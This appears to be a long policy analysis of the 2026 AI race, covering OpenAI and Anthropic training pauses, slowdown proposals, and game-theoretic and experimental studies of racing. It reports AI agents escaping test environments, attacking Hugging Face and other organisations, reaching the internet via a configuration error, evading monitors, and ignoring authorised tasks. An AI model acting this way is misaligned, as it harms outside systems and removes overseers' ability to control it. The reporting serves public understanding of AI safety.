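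The two sides are partly talking about different things. A Chinese company can be close behind, and even trying hard to catch up, without its government planning to dominate the world through superintelligence. American companies would feel commercial pressure from Kimi K3 in either case. But the case for accepting serious risks to win depends mostly on what the Chinese government would do with a lead, which test results don't show. There is good evidence of a close rival, but much weaker evidence that this rival would use a lead as the most worried Americans expect.

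A close Chinese competitor also complicates the case for caution. 80,000 Hours expects any dangers in the best American models to appear in Chinese ones about six months later. Even if American developers used their lead to make their own models safe, a Chinese company could then release an equally capable model without the same protections. An American slowdown would delay that model too if the Chinese company depends on American work. Otherwise, people would have only as long as the American lead lasts to prepare for it.

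### How much lead would be enough

Amodei writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on safety. Epoch estimates the American lead over China at only seven months. With that lead, a one-year American slowdown would keep the United States ahead only if it also delayed China by more than five months, and a two-year slowdown only if it delayed China by more than 17 months. If distillation and similar help stopped completely and the lead grew to 13 or 14 months, the United States could slow down for one year, but not two, and stay slightly ahead even if China weren't delayed at all.

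Amodei wants tighter chip controls and better security, which he thinks could widen the lead over three to five years. But he also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. By his own estimates, the danger could arrive well before much of the extra lead does. He would then have to rely on the existing lead, on China also slowing down, or on an agreement.

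The most useful evidence would be whether Chinese models fall further behind as American companies block distillation. If the gap grows steadily over the next year, Chinese models have probably depended on American ones about as much as ChinaTalk supposes. If Chinese models keep pace, the lead is harder to extend than ChinaTalk's analysis suggests, and an American slowdown would slow China less. Outside evaluators could also record when American companies finish their models, which would correct the largest known error in Epoch's method. Neither measurement would help much without better information about stolen models and smuggled chips, or an estimate of how long the safety work would take.

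On a trip to Washington, Qian met people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down. She asked them how big a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Amodei asks for a lead "as large as possible", and Anthropic's policy gives no figure. Sacks mentioned six to nine months, but only to say that it was too little. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

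Parrack comes closest to giving a working figure, though it is a ratio of computing power instead of a number of months. He suggests that the United States could devote, for example, twice as much computing power to AI research as China does, and use the rest for safety, security and running the models it already has. Someone would need to know how much computing power China was using for research, and to hold several competing American companies to a shared limit.

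## Training pauses and withheld AI models in 2026

American AI companies had no shared limit on their work in 2026. Whenever OpenAI or Anthropic paused training or withheld a model, it decided alone and set its own conditions for resuming, while a close competitor kept working.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In mid-July, AI agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment on their own initiative and attacked Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody, and Amodei considered the economic damage minimal, but OpenAI stopped far more than that test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks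 on the latest models it meant to release.

OpenAI announced all this on 18 August. Altman said that progress had become extremely rapid and that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety work. He wanted the whole field to agree on standards, but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports.

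By the time of the announcement, the two weeks were over and training had resumed under tighter controls. But much of the work on Astra was still suspended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of such a model. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was also on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement.

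The pause led to a rule for when OpenAI should stop a model's activity. The company's new monitoring system tracks how its most capable models use tools and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alarm indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

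It is less clear who could have refused to let the larger work resume. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), a spokesperson says that research leaders for each type of danger report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, the people responsible for objecting worked for OpenAI.

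On 20 September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, another model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. Two days into the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said agents could not trivially use any of the routes while hiding from its monitors.

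The evidence that it was safe to restart comes mostly from OpenAI. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

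Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had held back a model before the summer's break-ins. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June, and that this had probably cost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

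In late July Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In a post dated 31 August, it said it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

On November 30, Amodei announced Anthropic's longest training delay, which moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

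UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and more than a hundred other employees were due to follow. The company moved sensitive models to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would recover part of the lost time.

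Product releases also continued. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it kept some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

| Period | What the company stopped | How long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of Mythos | About 4 months | Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public |
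| Summer | Anthropic: some hacking evaluations and training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks, longer for some Astra work | Attack on Hugging Face; tests of Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
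| October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Poor results in internal tests |
| November to January | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | No incident |

### Proposals for slowing down together

The first public call for a joint slowdown that summer came from employees. The July incidents prompted "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which more than 1,000 people in the technology industry asked the American government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced systems. Their employers could not easily arrange one themselves.

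Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay. He had thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too limited for researchers to learn much from studying their faults. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because of the Hugging Face attack, which he urged every developer to treat as its own failure.

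He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check its training and its promises as well as its finished models. He cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. The last step would be coordination with China and other authoritarian states, within the limits set by the American lead.

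Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public is a much smaller concession than slowing research, since the July attack came from a company's own tests.

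On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all of which concern how a company supervises its work rather than how fast it proceeds. In November Amodei credited the accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

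Evaluators have so far received less access than promised. The blogger thezvi, who supports stronger rules, praises the companies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for letting evaluators in, but writes that the evaluators are not getting the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

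In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from voluntary steps to proposing a law. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run as well as before release, and to accept mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A regulator could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

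The most novel part would limit how quickly developers can use AI to improve AI. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build better models. Safety work would be exempt, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version with a 14-day wait.

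The length of the waiting period makes a large difference. If developers had to wait before using each new model to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower, and researchers could still use older models during the wait. But the voluntary rule would hardly slow a company that could train a better model every month.

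On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Alongside their capability thresholds, they propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise over time. Even a perfectly well-behaved system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it.

To measure capability, OpenAI prefers perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then:

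Perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has begun publishing its results, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways. A threshold that applied to all of them would therefore require a standard test. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts, so a regulator would still have to decide what level of prediction is dangerous.

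OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the model. This standard is awkward for the company, which had released Astra in September knowing it was harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI has not specified a threshold, so nobody can tell whether Astra's release would have been delayed.

The two November proposals differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants a regulator that can block a model, whereas OpenAI gives the government no particular role and does not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

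### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

An agreement between two companies to delay their next models could raise concerns under competition law, because customers would wait longer and have fewer choices. This is one reason to involve the government. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The difficulty applies to only some of what he and OpenAI propose. A company may generally pause on its own, even if a rival has just done so, provided the two have not agreed to it. A common testing method should also be easier to defend than a common release date, because it specifies what companies check but leaves them free to compete. OpenAI's thresholds fall between the two. OpenAI frames them as a safety standard, but a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to hold its model back.

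A law would remove most of the doubt, because companies that slow down to comply with a statute have not made an agreement with one another. But laws take time, and the President had already rejected a slowdown. Amodei therefore argues, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while they wait for a law, with the embedded evaluators checking compliance.

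Legal doubt may help explain why nobody arranged a joint pause in 2026, but it can't explain why the separate pauses were so short. No competition rule would have stopped OpenAI from waiting for METR and Redwood to verify its repairs.

### Incidents as the cause

The simplest explanation for the pauses is that the incidents made a theoretical danger visible to executives. This fits well with the timing at OpenAI, which restricted its research clusters after the attack on Hugging Face and stopped its most capable models after the escape on 20 September. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the July attack. A company would be unlikely to disrupt its own work that much for show.

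Martin, a former Treasury official who works on the national security risks of technology, also puts the Hugging Face attack first among the reasons the public debate changed (*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). His other reasons are an Anthropic report that users had sought help with research relevant to biological weapons, and the gradual effect of more scientists warning about AI while more people used it.

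Incidents don't explain every pause or withheld model. Anthropic withheld Mythos months before the July attack, and OpenAI suspended work on Astra partly because of what its tests suggested the model could do. OpenAI's rule on Critical models, published 16 months earlier, also influenced the Astra decision because it gave a worrying test result a definite consequence before anything had gone wrong.

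Anthropic's November delay fits the pattern least well, because Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. But he had cited the Hugging Face attack in September as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and the other had become more pressing. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration.

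That estimate is close to the doubling of AI progress that can trigger Anthropic's promises to delay. METR's measure is narrower than the policy's, and the promises have other conditions. Still, METR, an outside group, had found an effect close to the one Anthropic had singled out as dangerous, and the delay was under way the same month.

The METR figure also helps show how much a six-week pause would matter. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice last year's pace, it would make 24 months' worth of last year's progress in a year without a pause, and about 21 months' worth even with a complete halt of six weeks.

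### The price of waiting

Another possibility is that the companies paused when doing so was unlikely to put them behind their competitors. In November Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. Every training pause in 2026 was shorter than that, although Anthropic might still extend its own. Alberto makes a similar point about the whole industry in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the September essay. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for America to lose its position by slowing down.

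Mythos is the best evidence for this view, because Amodei himself described the delay as using up a lead. Anthropic was several months ahead and gave up much of that time. It had made a similar choice in 2022, when it had much less to fall back on. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei was running a start-up of about 50 people when he decided not to release the first Claude, because he worried about the consequences and did not want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The race began anyway, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

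A lead therefore makes restraint easier, but Anthropic has held back without a secure one. The 2022 decision also shows that a pause by one company may only delay a race. Anthropic put itself at a disadvantage, and the race began about three months later than it might have.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in 2026, but never in a shared pause that would have kept either from losing ground to the other. Martin describes them as caught in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down unless it knows that the other won't take advantage. That account would predict no pauses at all, so it explains why the pauses were short better than why they happened. OpenAI says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. The competitive harm is OpenAI's own claim, but it is plausible because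 Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into the pause.

Anthropic has also become less insistent that its rivals slow down too. According to Tech Trenches, its first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Its November delay does not have that condition.

### Commercial and regulatory motives

In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) listed several cynical interpretations of these decisions: the leading companies might want to shut out smaller competitors, cut their spending before selling shares, or cover for a shortage of computing power. Siegler also thought they might simply be afraid of what they were seeing. A shortage seems the least likely explanation for OpenAI, because the monitoring system it introduced that month uses extra computing power.

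The case against Anthropic rests mainly on the timing of its announcement. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for the share sale. The prospectus listed it as a risk to investors, because a postponement of "more than a month" might slow the company relative to its competitors. After the listing, Amodei presented the same delay as leadership on safety.

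The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account, because it shows that the company had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For these reasons, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something. The wider claim that Anthropic's warnings always come close to a product release or financing event is weak evidence. Between September and November the company published a prospectus, listed its shares and released at least three models, so an essay on almost any day would have been close to one of these events.

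Share prices do not show clearly whether investors see a delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the November announcement, but a widely followed stock index was adding the company at that day's close, so funds that track the index had to buy. The rise suggests that investors did not see six weeks as much of a loss, but nobody can separate their reaction to the announcement from the funds' buying. In September, AI shares had fallen when the heads of several companies endorsed a slowdown. Altman said that month that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing.

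Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the public to write rules that suited itself. The law Amodei now proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would spare small firms but burden a company trying to catch up, which would have to pay for testing and evaluators from much smaller revenues than Anthropic's.

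The charge grew stronger in October, when Politico reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for a regulator with broad powers and for federal rules that states could exceed. Either the company had changed its position under criticism (within days of the leak, one of its policy staff had promised to revise the draft) or it had been asking for less in private than in public.

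The economist Alex Tabarrok is not persuaded that this is regulatory capture. Companies usually capture their regulators slowly and mostly out of sight, he argues, whereas people are debating AI rules in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry. The leaked draft is a counterexample, since Anthropic had not meant the public to read it. But Amodei opposes any law that would shield AI companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause, and a company writing rules purely for its own benefit would be unlikely to take that position.

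Sincere concern can also serve a company's interests. Albergotti (2025), drawing on long experience of corporate claims, judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his colleagues were not faking their fears. In the same article, the commentator Liron Shapira agrees that the staff are sincere but thinks this makes it worse that they are building the technology, because their example reassures everyone else that it is acceptable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

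Commercial motives probably influenced how and when Anthropic publicised its delay and what kind of law it asked for, but they explain the pauses themselves less well. OpenAI interrupted its work after embarrassing failures, and Anthropic gave up part of the lead it had with Mythos. The incidents and test results explain when both companies paused, while competition seems to have limited how long they were willing to wait.

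### Before the harm or after it

OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and Anthropic's in the summer, came after models had escaped containment. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was one of many intrusions. The companies stopped before anything catastrophic happened, but they learned that their containment was inadequate only when it failed.

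The August repairs were also incomplete. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning after hardening its research environments, and within weeks a model had found a configuration error that opened a route to the internet. The company's own agents did not discover how many other routes there were until the second pause. With a longer first pause, OpenAI might have found them before the escape in September.

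OpenAI and Anthropic did better when the warning came from a test. Anthropic withheld Mythos before the public could misuse it. OpenAI suspended work on Astra when it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results. The November delay came before any incident with the model, which did not yet exist. In each case, a company changed its schedule because of bad news or a lack of good news.

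Both companies were therefore willing to stop work, but they soon resumed it. OpenAI announced that it had suspended much of its work on Astra, then released it 16 days later. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models after calling for the industry to slow down.

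thezvi would like a firmer commitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise this, or why it would do so in time. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei's stated objection to a pause is partly that authoritarian states would get ahead, and that would no longer apply.

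An easier test will come in January. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety, but he has not said what would satisfy him. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pre-training begins. Anthropic could answer this by publishing its conditions before January and letting METR or another evaluator report whether it met them and when training started.

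## What models and experiments say about racing and caution

The pauses of 2026 came amid break-ins, new test results and a share listing, so the record alone can't show how much longer they would have lasted without competitors. Game theorists instead imagine a race in which only a few things can vary and calculate what self-interested competitors would do. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and reasonable models differ even on whether a third competitor makes a race more dangerous.

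### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

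A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, because a rival would otherwise have won just as safely. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous by *d*. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

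*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

Every team takes full precautions if *μ*, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is at least *e* × *n*, the teams' level of hostility multiplied by their number. Below that threshold, safety falls as the teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises as *μ* increases.

When all teams' capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two teams. To catch a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it has no reason to try if the leader's safety is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at the maximum if the gap is larger than *e*.

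The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2, meaning that capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety does:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

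Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is then 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins in a larger field.

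### Why two rivals may be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) opens with atmospheric ignition and reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. Each of *N* rivals chooses *x*, how loosely it restrains its technology. For a bomb, *x* could be the yield, and for AI it could be how much a system may do independently. If any rival's *x* crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe. In the 2013 model, by contrast, only the winner's precautions matter.

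If nobody crosses the threshold, looser technology is stronger. A rival's chance of winning is its *x*^*α* divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^*α*. The exponent *α* measures decisiveness. When it is near 0, strength hardly matters, and when it is very high, the strongest rival almost always wins. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each rival, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth *π*, so *π* is the size of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe.

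The least careful rival sets the danger for everyone, so a rival that is more careful than another loses strength without making anyone safer. All of them therefore end up with the same *x*, and this shared level of caution depends only on the rival that values winning most. AI developers' competitor clauses rest on similar reasoning about being more careful than rivals.

The last term is the survival elasticity, *ε*, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when *x* rises by 1 per cent. If the chance of survival is 0.6 at *x* = 100 and 0.588 at *x* = 101, it has fallen by 2 per cent, so *ε* is 2. For the rivals to stop anywhere short of complete recklessness, they need a level of *x* at which:

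(*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*) × *α* ≤ *ε*

Here *π* is the prize for the most eager rival. The left side represents the temptation to loosen restraint a little further, and the right side represents the danger of doing so. The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because a rival might still gain from a large jump in *x*.

Suppose *α* = 10 and *π* = 0.1, which means the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. In Polborn's simplest example, where the risk of catastrophe is proportional to *x*, the left side also determines the lowest risk at which the rivals will stop.

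| Developers | Left side, *π* = 0.1 | Risk of catastrophe, *π* = 0.1 | Left side, *π* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 19% | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 18% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 15% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 14% | 2.29 |

With the smaller prize, rivals accept the most risk when there are two of them. When there are more, a little extra strength is less likely to beat all the others, but a catastrophe does each rival just as much harm. If the contest is more decisive, with *α* = 30, two rivals accept a risk of 42 per cent.

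Even at 19 per cent, each of the two has an expected payoff of about −0.15, which is worse than losing the race but surviving. Both would rather concede than race if conceding removed the danger, but one side's restraint does not remove the danger from the other side's bomb or AI. For the same reason, complete recklessness by everyone is also always stable in this model.

If the prize is large enough, however, adding a rival increases the temptation. This happens whenever *π* is greater than *N*² − *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of existing rivals. A third rival therefore increases the temptation if *π* is above 1, as the last column shows, and a fourth does so only if *π* is above 5.

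Someone with *π* above 1 would prefer a coin toss between victory and catastrophe to the certainty of surviving without the prize. Polborn thinks almost everybody would refuse that bet. But *π* becomes very large if defeat is nearly as bad as a catastrophe, because there is then little left to lose. In the 2013 model's terms, *π* equals *e*/(1 − *e*), so it is above 1 whenever enmity, *e*, is above 0.5. It is easy to imagine people in a war feeling that much enmity toward a rival.

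The result also depends on each rival's resources staying the same when another joins. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. One of the three economists had found a year earlier that extra rivals could help, so policymakers would need to check which assumption fits before basing a policy on the number of competitors.

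### A laboratory race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each player ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize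 if they were level.

Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The temptation to choose Unsafe is clearest in a nine-round race with the 90 per cent maximum. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize but runs a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, for an expected payoff of about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each has an expected payoff of only about 7 units.

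After the opening round, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, or their prediction that a person's taste for gambling would predict Unsafe choices.

They then looked for other patterns and reported that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often. In their fullest analysis, each step further behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were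 lower the further behind they were. The study's title therefore claims more than its data support.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. Players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so. This effect was weaker, and just short of significance, in a separate analysis that accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others overall.

An experiment like this can show more cleanly than any study of real companies how people respond to a competitor when everyone knows the rules. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself reduces caution. The rules also gave anyone who was losing little reason not to gamble, because only a winner could suffer a setback. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt people who had no part in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that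 real races involve many actors, regulation and reputations. Their players decided alone, for a bonus of at most £5, without a board, customers or colleagues who might resign.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, with up to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race. These results are weak evidence of how company executives would behave.

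Experts on AI regard competition as a serious danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. They rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, level with two other risks as the most severe of the 24 considered. They put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6 per cent, or about 7 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

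These figures are averages of opinions, and the experts were told in the description that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases. They judged how bad that would be, not whether competition has this effect. When they chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics did not rank among the top five.

### When competition need not reduce safety

All the theoretical models of racing described so far assume that precautions reduce speed or strength. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this loss an "alignment tax" and argues that a developer would normally wait before an irreversible decision that might go badly wrong. But when a catastrophe would affect everyone, waiting doesn't protect a developer from a rival's mistake, so developers deploy early no matter how large the danger is.

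Precautions sometimes slow a team only a little. The wartime check on atmospheric ignition took up a few theorists' time and delayed nothing. Some precautions also make a product better. As a reader suggested in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, an AI may have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world at all. If safety added to a team's score in the 2013 model instead of reducing it, the more careful of two equally skilled teams would win. This argument applies better to faults that customers notice than to harm to other people.

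Liability can fill part of that gap by making a developer pay for harm to outsiders. The developer may also face bad publicity and penalties from regulators. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI developers moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the risks for these reasons. They considered users and the public even more vulnerable. But a company can't pay out more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Liability therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to prevent a costly accident than the worst outcomes in these models.

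Self-interest can also favour restraint when winning isn't worth much more than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. In its main case, a country that wins by racing avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, while one that wins under a moratorium always avoids it. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

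Suppose the two are evenly matched, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a country that races alone is certain to win. If both hold back, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that breaks the moratorium can expect 0.85. Neither gains by breaking it as long as:

1 − *W*/2 ≥ 0.85, or *W* ≤ 0.3

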